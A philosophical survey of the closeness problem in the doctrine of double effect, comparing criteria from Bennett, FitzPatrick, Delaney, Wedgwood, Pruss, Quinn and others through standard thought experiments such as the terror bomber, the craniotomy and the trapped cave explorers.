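In the case Pruss thinks is harder, no gap remains between the intended means and the harm. An eccentric magnate, who always tells the truth and takes everything literally, promises to give billions to famine relief if you follow his instructions exactly. The money will save a million lives. He tells you to buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night, and kill the first mammal you see. That mammal is the zookeeper, and you shoot him. At your trial you say that you intended to kill a mammal, not a human being, because your plan didn't depend on the mammal being human.

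The prosecution can't appeal to earlier means here, because you did not first kill a human being and thereby bring about the death of a mammal. There was only one death. Bennett's bomber can at least claim that being inoperative for a week is less than being dead, but you can't claim any such difference, because everyone agrees that the mammal was the man.

Pruss points out that people intend things under descriptions, so even if the two deaths are identical, it doesn't follow that you intended both. He imagines that Marcus kills Cicero to rid a writer called Tully of a competitor, though Cicero and Tully are the same man. Marcus intends to kill Cicero, but saying that he intended to kill Tully would make no sense of his action. Marcus presumably doesn't know that Cicero is Tully, whereas you knew that you were shooting a human being. Pruss replies that knowledge changes what a person intends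 only if it helps to explain what he does. You shot the zookeeper in the heart because that is a good way to kill a mammal, and you would have done the same to an ape. His being human might have mattered to the explanation if you had killed him out of a personal grudge.

Pruss considers a quick way to defend the doctrine. The story works as an objection because everyone hears your defense as sophistry. But if it is sophistry, you did intend to kill a human being, and the doctrine already condemns you. A critic has to persuade us both that the killing was wrong and that you did not intend it, and making either claim more convincing tends to make the other less so. This is a good reply to a critic who only tells the story, but not to one who also has a theory of intention. Pruss thinks that his own account, on which we intend only what helps to explain our actions, supports the claim that you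 did not intend the killing, so he keeps the account and changes the doctrine.

Your defense has a weakness that the explorers' excuse lacks. Once you have seen the zookeeper, the magnate's instructions require you to kill *him*. If he runs, you have to chase him, and if you only wound him, you have to shoot again. By Bratman's marks of intention, you intend a particular man's death, and you know that he is a man. The explorers don't intend anyone's death in this way, because they would let the man go if the blast threw him clear alive. Pruss dismisses the idea of intending something about a particular individual, however described, as "an odd concept", but it seems less odd when someone is hunting a particular person through a zoo. You can deny that the zookeeper's humanity was part of your reason for killing him, but it is much harder to deny that you intended to kill him.

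### Whether intentions are so precise

These excuses assume that there is an exact answer to which features of an act its agent intends. In *What have I done?*, Chappell (2013) doubts this and retracts an earlier view that people intend an act only under the one description under which they do it. Chappell mainly argues against the idea that we fix our intentions by making little speeches to ourselves. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez had argued that a surgeon who performs a craniotomy may be choosing only to alter the child's physical dimensions. If so, Chappell replies, a nuclear bomber may say he intends to end the war by pressing a button, and a concentration camp guard may say he intends to keep his job by mixing chemicals.

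In Chappell's view, shared conventions determine what people intend, much as the conventions of a language determine what they have said. Someone who points a loaded gun at your head and pulls the trigger intends to kill you, whatever he tells himself, unless he misunderstands guns or thinks this one is a replica. Anscombe made a similar point about a man who claims he is only moving a knife through a region of space, when that space contains a human neck. Chappell adds that one act usually has several intentions. A cyclist may intend to get exercise, enjoy the fresh air and test a new bike without intending to change the regional health statistics, though he knows he will. So the explorers can't prove they didn't intend to kill the man just by proving they intended to clear the passage.

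This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from a single intention or from what agents silently tell themselves, but Bennett does neither. His test concerns what agents would have done if their beliefs had been different, and other people can often judge that better than the agents can. It also allows an act to have any number of intentions, as long as each one passes. Chappell must therefore rely on the conventions to resist Bennett.

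One objection to the conventions is that they are too incomplete to settle every case. Chappell answers that "maybe it is also incompletely determinate what we do and do not intend". If that is right, some effects of an act are neither definitely intended nor definitely unintended.

Suppose it is indeterminate whether Terror Bomber intends the deaths or only the appearance of death. He then can't truthfully say that he doesn't intend the deaths, so Bennett's argument fails. But we can't truthfully say that he does intend them either, and we would have to say this to condemn him under the doctrine of double effect. The closeness problem would therefore remain in the central cases, because a ban on intentional killing would not definitely apply to the raid that its defenders most often use to explain it.

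Chappell doesn't think the central cases are indeterminate, and regards the killing in a craniotomy as plainly intentional. But if only borderline cases lack an answer, Bennett can agree. Anscombe had dismissed worries about borderline cases by remarking that twilight doesn't stop us from telling day from night. Bennett answers that his difficulty is less like twilight than like a blazing sun in a black sky full of stars. He means that the best theory of intention he can find gives clearly wrong answers about cases in which we are not in doubt, and admitting that other cases are borderline doesn't correct those answers.

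Ordinary conventions for describing actions may count too much as intended. Chappell holds that once someone has completed an action, asking what he intended is much the same as asking what he did intentionally. Many people would say that Strategic Bomber, who drops bombs beside a school, killed the children intentionally, so on this view he intended to kill them. To avoid this result for someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one, Chappell claims that nobody following ordinary conventions would, without qualification, call this an act of killing. That is doubtful even for the trolley, and it is very hard to believe of Strategic Bomber. Anyone who wants to use the conventions to condemn Terror Bomber but not Strategic Bomber still has to explain why Terror Bomber's intention includes the deaths he knows he will cause and Strategic Bomber's does not.

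## Proposed criteria for when a harm is too close to the means

Many philosophers have looked for a criterion of closeness to explain why Terror Bomber intends the deaths he causes and Strategic Bomber does not. On such a criterion, anyone who intends a means and knows that a harm is close to it also intends the harm. The criterion has to count the harms in the cave, craniotomy and terror raid cases as close to the means, even if Terror Bomber replies that he only needs people to look dead. It must not count the deaths in the school next door as close to the destruction of the munitions plant. To avoid backsolving, we also have to be able to apply it without first deciding who acted wrongly.

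### The relations that Bennett rejects

Bennett examined the obvious candidate criteria in *The Act Itself* (1995). Chyrowicz goes through them in turn in *Niebezpieczne związki* (2023), a Polish-language survey of the debate.

The simplest criterion is that a harm is too close to the means when the two are the same event. If the crushing of the child's skull is the same event as the child's death, the surgeon can't intend one without the other. But the death may come a second or less after the crushing, so someone could count them as two events. Terror Bomber could then say that he intends the tearing of his victims' bodies but not their deaths, which also follow after a brief gap. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss restates Bennett's difficulty as a dilemma about how finely we count events. If every difference in description makes a different event, Terror Bomber can say that he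 intends the deaths-as-a-means-to-peace and not the deaths. If we count more coarsely, the explosion of Strategic Bomber's bombs is the same event as the killing of the children, so in intending the explosion he also intends the killing.

A criterion based on identity between *acts* includes too much, because Strategic Bomber's act of dropping his bombs is also his act of killing the children. Similarly, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one kills that person with the same hand movement.

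Bennett then turns from events and acts to states of affairs, such as *that the skull is crushed* and *that the child is dead*. Perhaps the second is too close to the first if the first makes it causally inevitable. The deaths in the cave, the craniotomy and the terror raid all meet this condition, but so do the deaths in the school and the death of a fetus when a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. The criterion therefore amounts to the broad view of intention.

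Causal inevitability includes too many harms, while logical entailment is much stricter and excludes almost all of them. One thing logically entails another when it would be a contradiction for the first to be true without the second. A surgeon who intends to crush a skull therefore intends to change its shape. But there is no contradiction in supposing that God restores the child's head after the operation, or that in some other world crushing a skull is the first stage of a treatment. By this criterion, the surgeon would not intend the child's death, and by the same reasoning the explorers and Terror Bomber would not intend the deaths they cause.

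Bennett ends with a looser proposal, quoted by Delaney, that two things are tightly bound if separating them is "what the plain man would call inconceivable". We can fairly easily imagine bombs accurate enough to hit the plant and miss the school, or a way of bringing a fetus to term outside the womb. But we have no idea what it would be like to crush a baby's head without killing the baby, or to put people back together after a bomb has blown them apart. This test gives the usual verdicts on both bombers, the cave and the craniotomy. It also distinguishes two of Bennett's own examples, since a broken union might recover but nobody knows how to turn ashes back into the building the arsonist burned.

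Delaney objects with a case in which the munitions lie directly under a school, so the pilot has to bomb the school to reach them. We can imagine some of the children surviving, so the test seems to count their deaths as unintended, but Delaney thinks this pilot plainly intends to kill them. Delaney also can't tell what the test implies about someone who kills one of two conjoined twins who share vital organs. Chyrowicz adds that what one ordinary person finds inconceivable may make perfect sense to another. Technology can also change what people can conceive of without changing their plans. A surgeon who removed a cancerous womb in 1850 probably couldn't have imagined the fetus surviving outside it, but a surgeon today can. It would be strange if the first intended to kill the fetus and the second did not, when both wanted only to stop the cancer.

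### Causing a harm and constituting it

FitzPatrick looks for a relation stronger than causal inevitability but weaker than identity. He proposes that a harm is too close to an intended means when the relation between them is constitutive, not merely causal. One state of affairs constitutes another when the second consists in the first, rather than being a further result of it.

When someone diverts the trolley, its change of direction and the death of the man on the side track are two different states of affairs. The first leads to the second only because the trolley goes on to hit him. In the cave, the dynamite blows the man's body apart, and his death consists in this and is not a later effect of it. FitzPatrick concludes that the explorers can't aim at blowing the man to bits without aiming at his death, just as nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target. Likewise,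 the surgeon can't aim at crushing the child's skull without aiming at the child's serious injury or death, because the crushing constitutes that harm.

The criterion also gives the right verdicts on the two bombers. The destruction of the plant doesn't constitute any harm to the children, though the bombing does cause them harm. Ordinary bombs make people look dead by destroying their bodies, and this destruction constitutes their deaths, which answers Terror Bomber's claim that he makes people look dead by hitting them, not by killing them.

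FitzPatrick still needs his earlier point that agents intend every step of the method they adopt. Foot's explorers had a second excuse, that they wanted only to blast the man out of the cave, and his leaving the cave does not constitute his death. But they get him out by blowing him to bits, so they intend that too, and it does constitute his death. We therefore have to identify each step the agent takes and ask what it constitutes.

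Because the relation holds between states of affairs, FitzPatrick can accept that diverting the trolley and killing the man are one act. He can also accept that a harm is certain without counting it as intended. H. L. A. Hart had suggested that a harm is too close if it is "invariably connected" with the kind of thing the agent does, and Warren Quinn found counterexamples. FitzPatrick replies that what matters is how the means and the harm are related in the particular case, not how often actions of that kind lead to that harm.

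Delaney objected in an earlier article that it seems harsh to say the surgeon wants the child dead. FitzPatrick answers, as he does to Terror Bomber, that someone can intend a death as a means without wanting it for its own sake. This is correct, but the answer works only if the constitutive relation does what FitzPatrick claims. By Bratman's marks of intention, the surgeon plans and adjusts the crushing of the skull but does nothing further to ensure the death. Someone who trusts those marks can therefore accept that the crushing constitutes the death and still deny that the surgeon intends the death. FitzPatrick's main argument against this position is the comparison with the target and the absurdity of the surgeon's excuse.

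### Harder cases for the constitutive account

The examples so far are easy because the harm is immediate and the agent acts directly on the victim's body. FitzPatrick varies these two features separately.

In the first variation, a woman cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes, knowing that there is no doctor to stop the bleeding and that he will probably die. He dies the next day. His death is a separate event that the wound causes but does not constitute, so she need not intend it. FitzPatrick says the same of a surgeon who needs only to scratch the child's skull, when the scratch leads to fatal complications, and of Bennett's politician who breaks up the union.

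The result for the knife is plausible, but it depends on the weapon. McMahan's defender, who has to use a flame-thrower at close range, seems to be in the same position as the explorers, because burning her attacker's body constitutes his death. So if both women want only to stop an attack and know that the attacker will die, then by this criterion only the one with the flame-thrower intends to kill, whereas followers of Aquinas want the same verdict on both.

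In the second variation, the harm is immediate but happens to something other than what the agent acts on. When a surgeon removes a cancerous womb, the fetus dies at about the same time, but its death and the womb's removal are different events. FitzPatrick compares this to someone who needs a plank and pulls it out from under a person standing on it. The person falls immediately and gets hurt, but the injury does not consist in the plank's removal. Whoever pulled out the plank may well have acted wrongly, but did not intend the injury.

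Chyrowicz disagrees with FitzPatrick about the hysterectomy case. The death of a fetus is not part of hysterectomy in general, but Chyrowicz thinks this operation constitutes the death because the patient is pregnant and the fetus cannot live outside her body. FitzPatrick can answer that these facts about the patient make the death more certain without changing how it comes about. That answer is harder to defend given what he says about a third kind of case.

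To kill one militant, a pilot destroys the whole area around him, including the civilians who live there. Their presence is incidental to his plan, just as the children's presence is incidental to Strategic Bomber's plan. But Strategic Bomber can honestly say that he is trying to hit only the plant, while the area bomber's method is to destroy everything within a certain distance. FitzPatrick holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying its occupants, much as erasing a computer file erases the text in it. The area bomber therefore can't claim to be aiming at the area and not at the people. FitzPatrick still thinks that terror bombing is usually worse, since Terror Bomber seeks civilians out and uses their deaths.

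If destroying an area constitutes destroying whoever is in it, then destroying a womb should constitute destroying the fetus in it. A surgeon who removed a cancerous womb would not intend the death, but one who treated the cancer by burning the womb away would. Strategic Bomber raises a similar problem. Suppose the only bomb that can break through the plant's roof also flattens the whole block. The bomber's aim is the same as before, but he is now using the kind of blunt weapon that FitzPatrick says leaves no room to aim at one thing and not another. If the standard Strategic Bomber becomes an area bomber once his bombs are large enough, the account no longer supports the verdict it was meant to explain.

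The details of the method matter just as much in the cave case. Chyrowicz notes that Anscombe treated blowing the man up and moving a block of stone that will crush his skull as parallel ways out of the cave. On FitzPatrick's account, they seem to differ. The stone's movement seems to cause the crushing, as the trolley's movement does, so the explorers who move the stone need not intend the man's death.

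Mark Johnston's case of the enemy watching video screens may be the best counterexample. It closely resembles a case of FitzPatrick's, in which a bomber plans to flatten an empty city so that the enemy government, watching from afar, will think the inhabitants are dead. The bomber learns that they have returned and bombs the city anyway. FitzPatrick says the deaths are too close to the city's destruction to count as side effects. But in Johnston's case the screens show only that nuclear weapons have gone off, and the attackers don't need anything on the ground to be destroyed. The explosions cause both the destruction and the deaths. So on FitzPatrick's view, the attackers would intend to kill people if the enemy were looking for ruins, but not if it were looking for flashes.

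FitzPatrick himself raises a different problem, about relations that hold by convention. At a certain university, a student with an F in any class is ineligible for financial aid. Under the rules, having an F *is* being ineligible, so the F does not cause the ineligibility. But a teacher who knows the rule, dislikes it, and fails a bad student does not seem to intend the loss of aid. FitzPatrick considers saying that the teacher does intend it, but prefers to restrict his criterion to natural relations. He explains the exception by saying that the teacher can attribute the rule to other people, whereas the explorers can't say that somebody else made explosions fatal. In its final form, the criterion covers a harm only if the intended means constitutes it, the relation is natural, and the agent knows of the relation.

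This explanation has an odd consequence. Suppose two teachers each give an F to an essay simply because it is bad, but one of them served on the committee that adopted the rule and so can't attribute it to other people. That may make her more responsible for what happens to her student, but it doesn't seem to change what she intends when she grades the essay. The exception therefore seems to concern responsibility more than intention.

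FitzPatrick admits that his account has gray areas, and he refuses to give necessary and sufficient conditions for constitution because he thinks they would be artificially precise. This is a fair defense when the problem is how soon after a knife wound a death must come, but it doesn't help with area bombing or Johnston's screens. In those cases we know exactly what happens and when, but not whether to describe the means as an explosion, the destruction of a place, or the destruction of the people in it.

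### A second intention to kill

Before settling for felt closeness, Delaney considers one precise rule for agents who deceive. Under this rule, if someone acts to make people appear dead and foresees that this will kill them, we should treat the agent as intending their deaths when applying double effect. The rule covers Terror Bomber and Johnston's attackers, but not the explorers, who don't care how anything looks. Delaney rejects it for the same reason he rejects backsolving.

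Delaney's own proposal, *intention consolidation*, draws partly on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In one version, a person has a single complex intention that covers two effects when they feel excessively close, so the man's death is part of the explorers' means. In the version Delaney prefers, the explorers intend to blow the man up as a means and also intend his death as an unwelcome end in itself, and a rational person who has the first intention can't avoid having the second.

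Delaney acknowledges two difficulties. A means is normally useful, but the man's death is no use to the explorers. An end is normally something a person wants, but they don't want him to die. He thinks the second difficulty is easier to accept, since people often say that they intend to do something they don't want to do. But someone who says this about going to the dentist still makes an appointment and turns up. If the man survived the blast, the explorers would do nothing to bring about his death, and would presumably call for help. If they can have an end that they would try to prevent, very little of the ordinary idea of an end remains.

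Delaney also hypothesizes that some effects feel close because the agent has turned innocent people into targets. His cases include a pilot who has to bomb a school to hit the munitions beneath it, another who steers his bombs by the children's movements, and a marksman who shoots through a hostage to hit a terrorist. He also considers tuna fishermen who look for dolphins, because tuna swim underneath them, and cast their nets over both. He thinks the fishermen intend to catch and kill the dolphins even though they would rather not, but he allows that reasonable people may disagree.

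People can reasonably disagree about some of these cases. A pilot who steers by the children needs them to be there but does not need them to die. The marksman is more like the explorers, because the bullet has to pass through the hostage's body. Targeting therefore covers at least two relations, and only the marksman's involves doing something harmful to the victim as a step in the plan.

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue in *So Close, Yet So Far* (2015) that the proposed solutions all fall short. Chyrowicz reports that they find Delaney's principles as imprecise as Bennett's test of inconceivability. That criticism is correct, and Delaney largely concedes it.

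Alison Hills gives a different reason to think that these agents have a second intention. A *thin* plan contains only an end and whatever the agent must do to reach it, but most people's plans contain more. The explorers know that if the man somehow survives, he will be in a dreadful state. Most people would rather kill him quickly than leave him like that, so the explorers probably intend the explosion to be fatal. Terror Bomber has no better way of making people look dead than killing them, so he too has a reason to include their deaths in his plan.

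Hills offers this as an argument from probability, and it doesn't show that every such agent intends to kill. Nelkin and Rickless apply it to the craniotomy, with a paradoxical result. A compassionate surgeon has more reason than a callous one to ensure that the child doesn't survive with a crushed skull. So the kinder the surgeon is, the more likely he is to intend the child's death, and a surgeon who never thinks about the child's suffering may not intend the death at all. Defenders of the doctrine want to condemn the operation whoever performs it, so they can't rely on what a humane person would add to the plan.

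### Intending something bad other than the death

Unlike the proposals so far, Ralph Wedgwood's 2011 argument doesn't depend on showing that the explorers and the surgeon intend a death. He argues that what they admit to intending is bad enough. On his version of double effect, we have a stronger reason not to do something if a bad state of affairs is one of its intended effects than if it is an unintended effect. The explorers intend that a man's body be in pieces, which is a bad state of affairs even apart from his death.

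Chyrowicz sets out Wedgwood's definition of a bad state of affairs. It has two conditions:

1. A virtuous person who knew the true moral generalizations about what normally happens would expect things that made the occurrence of this state of affairs bad news.
2. In the case at hand, those expectations turn out to be more or less correct.

In Wedgwood's example, someone pushes a man with a heavy backpack off a bridge to stop a trolley. "A trolley has hit a man" is bad news, because such collisions normally injure or kill people and this one does, whereas "a trolley has changed tracks" is not, because normally nobody gets hurt. So the person who pushes the man has a bad intention, and the person who diverts the trolley does not. The second condition presumably protects the surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient, since losing a leg normally makes someone's life worse but doesn't in this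 case.

The definition works well for several cases that are difficult for FitzPatrick. It is terrible news that nuclear weapons have gone off over towns, so Johnston's attackers have a bad intention whether the enemy is looking for ruins or for flashes. It is bad news that bombs have torn people apart, even before we know whether they are dead, so Terror Bomber also has a bad intention. By contrast, "A munitions plant is in ruins" may be good news to a virtuous person on Strategic Bomber's side.

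Nelkin and Rickless, like Di Nucci, object that the result depends on how much we put into the report. The virtuous person also gets bad news if we say that the trolley has turned onto a track where a worker is trapped, or if we mention the school when reporting the raid on the plant. Wedgwood can reply that the report should include only what the agent intends, and the person who diverts the trolley doesn't intend that anyone be on the track. This is a good reply, but we must then settle how to describe the intended state of affairs before we can apply the test. Pruss's zookeeper case shows why this matters. If the killer intends only that the first mammal he sees be dead, the news is not nearly as bad as the truth, because a virtuous person would expect the dead mammal to be an antelope.

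T. A. Cavanaugh also avoids claiming that the surgeon intends the child's death. Extending Bratman's account of intention, he points out that the surgeon chooses his instruments and guides his hands in order to crush the child's skull. The surgeon therefore intends to do an innocent human being serious physical harm, and Cavanaugh thinks this is enough to rule the operation out. A surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb has no such intention. He would operate the same way if she were not pregnant, and he would not have failed if the fetus somehow lived.

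According to Nelkin and Rickless, Cavanaugh's account describes the surgeon's intention to crush the skull in detail but never explains why he can't have that intention without intending to kill. In *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017), Stuchlik replies to them and, as Chyrowicz notes, defends Cavanaugh. If the doctrine forbids intending serious bodily harm as well as death, Cavanaugh may not owe the explanation that Nelkin and Rickless ask for. In *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021), Stuchlik argues that the doctrine of double effect does not need a criterion of closeness.

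Anscombe's work suggests why someone might think so. She held that the facts about the means a person chooses "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit" (quoted by FitzPatrick). If the surgeon must admit that he means to crush a child's head, the doctrine can condemn what he intends, and nobody has to find a further connection between the crushing and the death.

Bennett could object again that the surgeon's plan needs the skull to be narrower but does not need this to be *harmful*. FitzPatrick's Terror Bomber similarly denies that he intends even to harm anyone. So some closeness between the crushing and the harm still seems necessary. But this is a much easier case for a constitutive relation than the one FitzPatrick usually defends. People can argue about whether death is a later event than the crushing of a skull, but a crushed skull is itself an injury, not merely a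 cause of one. An account that prohibits intended injury therefore needs to rely on constitution only in the clearest cases.

This approach applies only when the plan includes an injury, so it doesn't cover Johnston's attackers, who set off explosions but don't need anything to happen to anybody's body. The woman who cuts her attacker with a knife does intend to injure him, so anyone who takes this approach has to justify self-defense in some other way, for example by saying that attackers lose their right not to be hurt.

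### What a plan accomplishes

In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, Pruss reformulates the doctrine without the word "intend" so that it condemns the man who shoots the zookeeper. Every agent has an action plan, which includes an end and the things to be done for the sake of that end. The agent *accomplishes* whatever actually fulfills all or part of the plan. Effects beyond the plan are not accomplishments, because the action would have been just as successful without them. For example, when Marcus kills Cicero, some worms get a meal, but feeding them is not one of Marcus's accomplishments.

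Unlike intending, accomplishing does not depend on how we describe things. Someone who accomplishes one thing also accomplishes anything identical to it. If Marcus accomplishes Cicero's death, he accomplishes Tully's death, since Cicero is Tully. Likewise, if the zookeeper is the first mammal in the zoo, someone who accomplishes that mammal's death accomplishes the zookeeper's death. Pruss's new principle is that an action is intrinsically wrong because of an evil it results in if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. The evil must be *basic*, meaning bad in itself and not only because of what it leads to.

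This brings back Bennett's dilemma about counting events, since Strategic Bomber accomplishes the explosion of his bombs. Pruss accepts the coarse way of counting but denies that the explosion is identical with the children's deaths, because it is their cause and a cause is always distinct from its effect. Nor is a cause of death bad in itself, since a person might die from drinking a cup of water under the right circumstances. If "the killing of the children" means an event that includes their deaths, it is larger than the explosion, and Strategic Bomber doesn't accomplish it. If the phrase means only the event that caused their deaths, he accomplishes it, but that event is not a basic evil.

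Because Pruss distinguishes cause from effect, his new principle also fails to condemn some actions that he thinks are wrong. Someone who throws a large bystander in front of a trolley needs the bystander's body to absorb the trolley's energy. That absorption causes the death and so is not identical with it, which means the principle does not condemn the action. Pruss therefore adds a second principle, that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. The collision is itself a grave danger to the bystander, whereas a trolley's taking a particular track is dangerous only if someone is there, and the plan does not include anyone's being there. The second principle makes an exception for consent because Pruss thinks that a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades.

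The explorers and the surgeon seem to fall under one principle or the other. Pruss counts decapitation as a cause of death that is evil in itself, so he could presumably say the same of blowing a man apart or crushing a child's skull. The principle about danger also covers Johnston's attackers, if their plan requires the bombs to go off over inhabited places. When a bomber sets his sights by the civilians, Pruss counts the explosion's nearness to them as one of the bomber's accomplishments.

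But Pruss's account no longer distinguishes agents by their states of mind. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill the noisy mammal next door, which he believes is a rat, and pumps chlorine gas under the door. The mammal is his neighbor Jennifer. Fred has perhaps accomplished her death, so what he did was intrinsically wrong, though he is not to blame for killing her if his ignorance was innocent. Similarly, if a company director tells a subordinate to do "whatever it takes" to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices, she has accomplished the bombing even if she never imagined it. These may be reasonable judgments about wrongdoing, but they don't help anyone who wants to know what Terror Bomber *intends*, for instance to predict what he would do if his victims turned out to be in shelters.

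Pruss acknowledges that the account also makes moral questions depend on difficult metaphysical ones. If a person and the human animal are distinct, a killer might accomplish the animal's death without accomplishing the person's. Pruss thinks such a killer is obviously a murderer, and takes this as an argument against the view that the two are distinct. He leaves open exactly what kinds of things accomplishments are and how to count them.

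### How the criteria compare

Chyrowicz finds that each proposal settles some cases and fails in others, and suggests this is because the cases are too different to fit one model. She recommends judging at least some of them individually, as Aquinas did with self-defense. That would avoid the counterexamples, but without a general account of what agents intend, it would be hard not to infer their intentions from a moral verdict we had already reached.

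The table shows how the criteria apply to the main cases. "Yes" means that the harm counts against the agent as an intended harm would. Terror Bomber here is the version who says he only needs to hit people hard enough to make them look dead, and Johnston's attackers are the ones who need only the flashes. Some entries extend a criterion to a case that the criterion's author does not discuss.

| Criterion | Cave and craniotomy | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber | Johnston's attackers | Zookeeper |
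|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Usual judgment* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same event as the means | Depends how we count | Depends how we count | Depends how we count | Depends how we count | Depends how we count |
| Same act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causally inevitable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logically entailed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Inconceivable without the harm (Bennett) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
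| Means constitutes the harm (FitzPatrick) | Yes | Yes | No, unless the bomb is very large | No | Yes |
| Felt closeness (Delaney) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intended state of affairs is bad (Wedgwood) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Plan accomplishes the harm (Pruss) | As injury or danger | As injury or danger | No | As danger | Yes |

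## Answers that need no criterion of closeness

Philosophers look for a criterion of closeness because they think the doctrine of double effect can condemn Terror Bomber only if he intends the deaths he causes. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, rejects that assumption. He lets Terror Bomber say that he intends only to make people look dead, and lets Foot's cave explorers say that they intend only to blow a man to pieces, but he changes the doctrine so that these excuses no longer help. Germain Grisez and his followers keep the doctrine and accept many such excuses, so they must either find another reason to condemn the acts or stop condemning them. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon think that people's intentions don't normally affect what they may do, so for them it doesn't matter whether the excuses are true.

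### Direct and indirect agency

In what Quinn calls *direct agency*, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and it also harms them. In *indirect agency*, the agent either has no such plan for the people he harms, or has one that plays no part in harming them. The revised doctrine says that harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. It condemns Terror Bomber without asking whether he intends any deaths:

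1. He intends his bombs to hit civilians.
2. He intends this because it will help to frighten Enemy into surrendering, whether the civilians die or only look dead.
3. The bombs kill the civilians.
4. So he harms them by direct agency.

Even Bennett's bomber has to admit that he intends that the civilians "be violently impacted by the explosion of his bombs", a phrase that McMahan quotes. The explorers and the surgeon who performs a craniotomy belong with Terror Bomber, because they plan to do something to their victims' bodies. Strategic Bomber has no plans for the children in the school, so he harms them by indirect agency. So does a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, because the surgeon has no plan for the fetus.

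The distinction also applies to letting people come to harm. In a pair of cases that Fischer and colleagues take from Quinn, doctors don't have enough resources to treat everyone with a deadly disease. In the first case, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure, and those who are harder to cure go without. In the second, they leave the harder-to-cure patients untreated to learn more about the disease, and so make use of them in a way that the doctors in the first case don't.

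Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victims are available for his or her purposes. If people can serve a goal only by losing something their rights protect, such as their lives or their freedom, they should normally serve it only voluntarily.

Quinn also has an answer for a bomber much like Johnston's attackers, who need only the flash of their bombs. In an example he attributes to the philosopher David Lewis, enemy leaders will believe a city is destroyed when they see bombs explode over it, an instant before the blast kills anyone. The bomber doesn't need anything to happen to the people below, but Quinn replies that the bomber intends to explode bombs over them, and so involves them in his plan. This answer is less secure than the verdict on Terror Bomber. The leaders would have seen the same flash if the inhabitants had secretly left, so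 it isn't clear that the people's presence serves the bomber's purpose.

Fischer and colleagues change the example so that this answer no longer works. Suppose the plane turns toward the city, producing an optical illusion that convinces the leaders. The turn also starts an unstoppable automatic process that releases the bombs. The bomber's plan now needs only the illusion. Quinn seems to have to say that the bomber acts by indirect agency, although killing the inhabitants this way seems no easier to justify than killing them in Lewis's case.

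### Jack, Bill and the hospital

Fischer and colleagues have a simpler counterexample. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is sitting nearby. To get rid of him, Jack makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear it, and a drunk driver hits and kills him. Jack furthered his own purpose by involving Sam in the trip, and Sam died on the way. Quinn limits his doctrine to acts that violate somebody's rights, but Jack's lie violated Sam's right not to be deceived. So Jack seems to have harmed Sam by direct agency, though he intended nothing worse than a wasted trip.

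A natural reply is that the doctrine covers only harms the agent foresees. The critics therefore suppose that Jack knows drunk drivers are racing near the coffeehouse and expects one of them to kill Sam. Getting Sam to go there for the sake of a private conversation is appalling. But Sam's death has the same place in Jack's plan as the children's deaths have in Strategic Bomber's, because Jack needs only to have Sam out of the library, and his plan would work just as well if Sam arrived safely.

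One could also read the definition more strictly, so that the harm has to come from the very aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the drive to the coffeehouse killed Sam, and Jack could have got him out of the library in many other ways. On this reading Jack's agency is indirect. But Terror Bomber can then say that the civilians' *looking* dead helped him, and that with good enough special effects he could have arranged this without killing them. To get the usual verdict on both men, Quinn would have to say how tightly the harm must be tied to the useful part of the involvement, which is the closeness problem again.

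I think his best option is to keep the looser reading and accept that Jack harms Sam by direct agency. Jack moves Sam around for his own convenience, and Sam dies as a result, which fits the complaint that Jack treats Sam as available for his purposes. But the revised doctrine then no longer matches the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it, since by Bratman's marks of intention Jack doesn't intend Sam's death. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rescue that distinction, as FitzPatrick does with the constitutive account.

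Defining direct agency partly by what actually causes the harm creates another difficulty. Suppose Terror Bomber aims at a school, misses, and hits a hospital. He had no plans for the patients, and what he planned for the schoolchildren never happened. His agency is therefore indirect, which makes his act easier to justify under the doctrine just because he missed. Fischer and colleagues add the case of Bill, who drives to the coffeehouse to run Sam over. Sam is distracted by Bill's flashy car, swerves in front of a truck, and dies before Bill can carry out his plan. Under this definition, Bill harms Sam indirectly, while Jack, who only told a lie, harms Sam directly.

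Three further cases concern a bomb in a black box, which sits in a library beside some valuable books in a vermilion box:

| Case | What we do | How Mary dies | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask Mary, who knows nothing of the bomb, to fetch the black box | The bomb explodes as she carries it away | Direct |
| 2 | Give her a steel case and ask her to put the books in it | She forgets, carries away the black box instead, and it explodes | Indirect |
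| 3 | Carry the black box to the far side of the library, where she is working, and run | It explodes beside her | Indirect |

In each case we expect Mary to die, and the books survive. It is hard to believe that our act is easier to justify in the second case just because Mary forgot her instructions. But this case, like those of the hospital and Bill, shows only that Quinn should have defined direct agency by what the agent *intends* to happen.

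The third case raises a deeper problem because our intentions really do differ. Mary's presence beside the bomb does not help us, yet Fischer and colleagues find our conduct just as hard to justify as sending her to fetch it. But this may be because no collection of books is worth a life, and because we could have warned her or put the bomb somewhere else. Suppose instead that the bomb threatens five people, and the only other place to put it is the table where Mary is sitting. Moving it there looks rather like diverting a trolley, while tricking her into carrying it still looks like using her.

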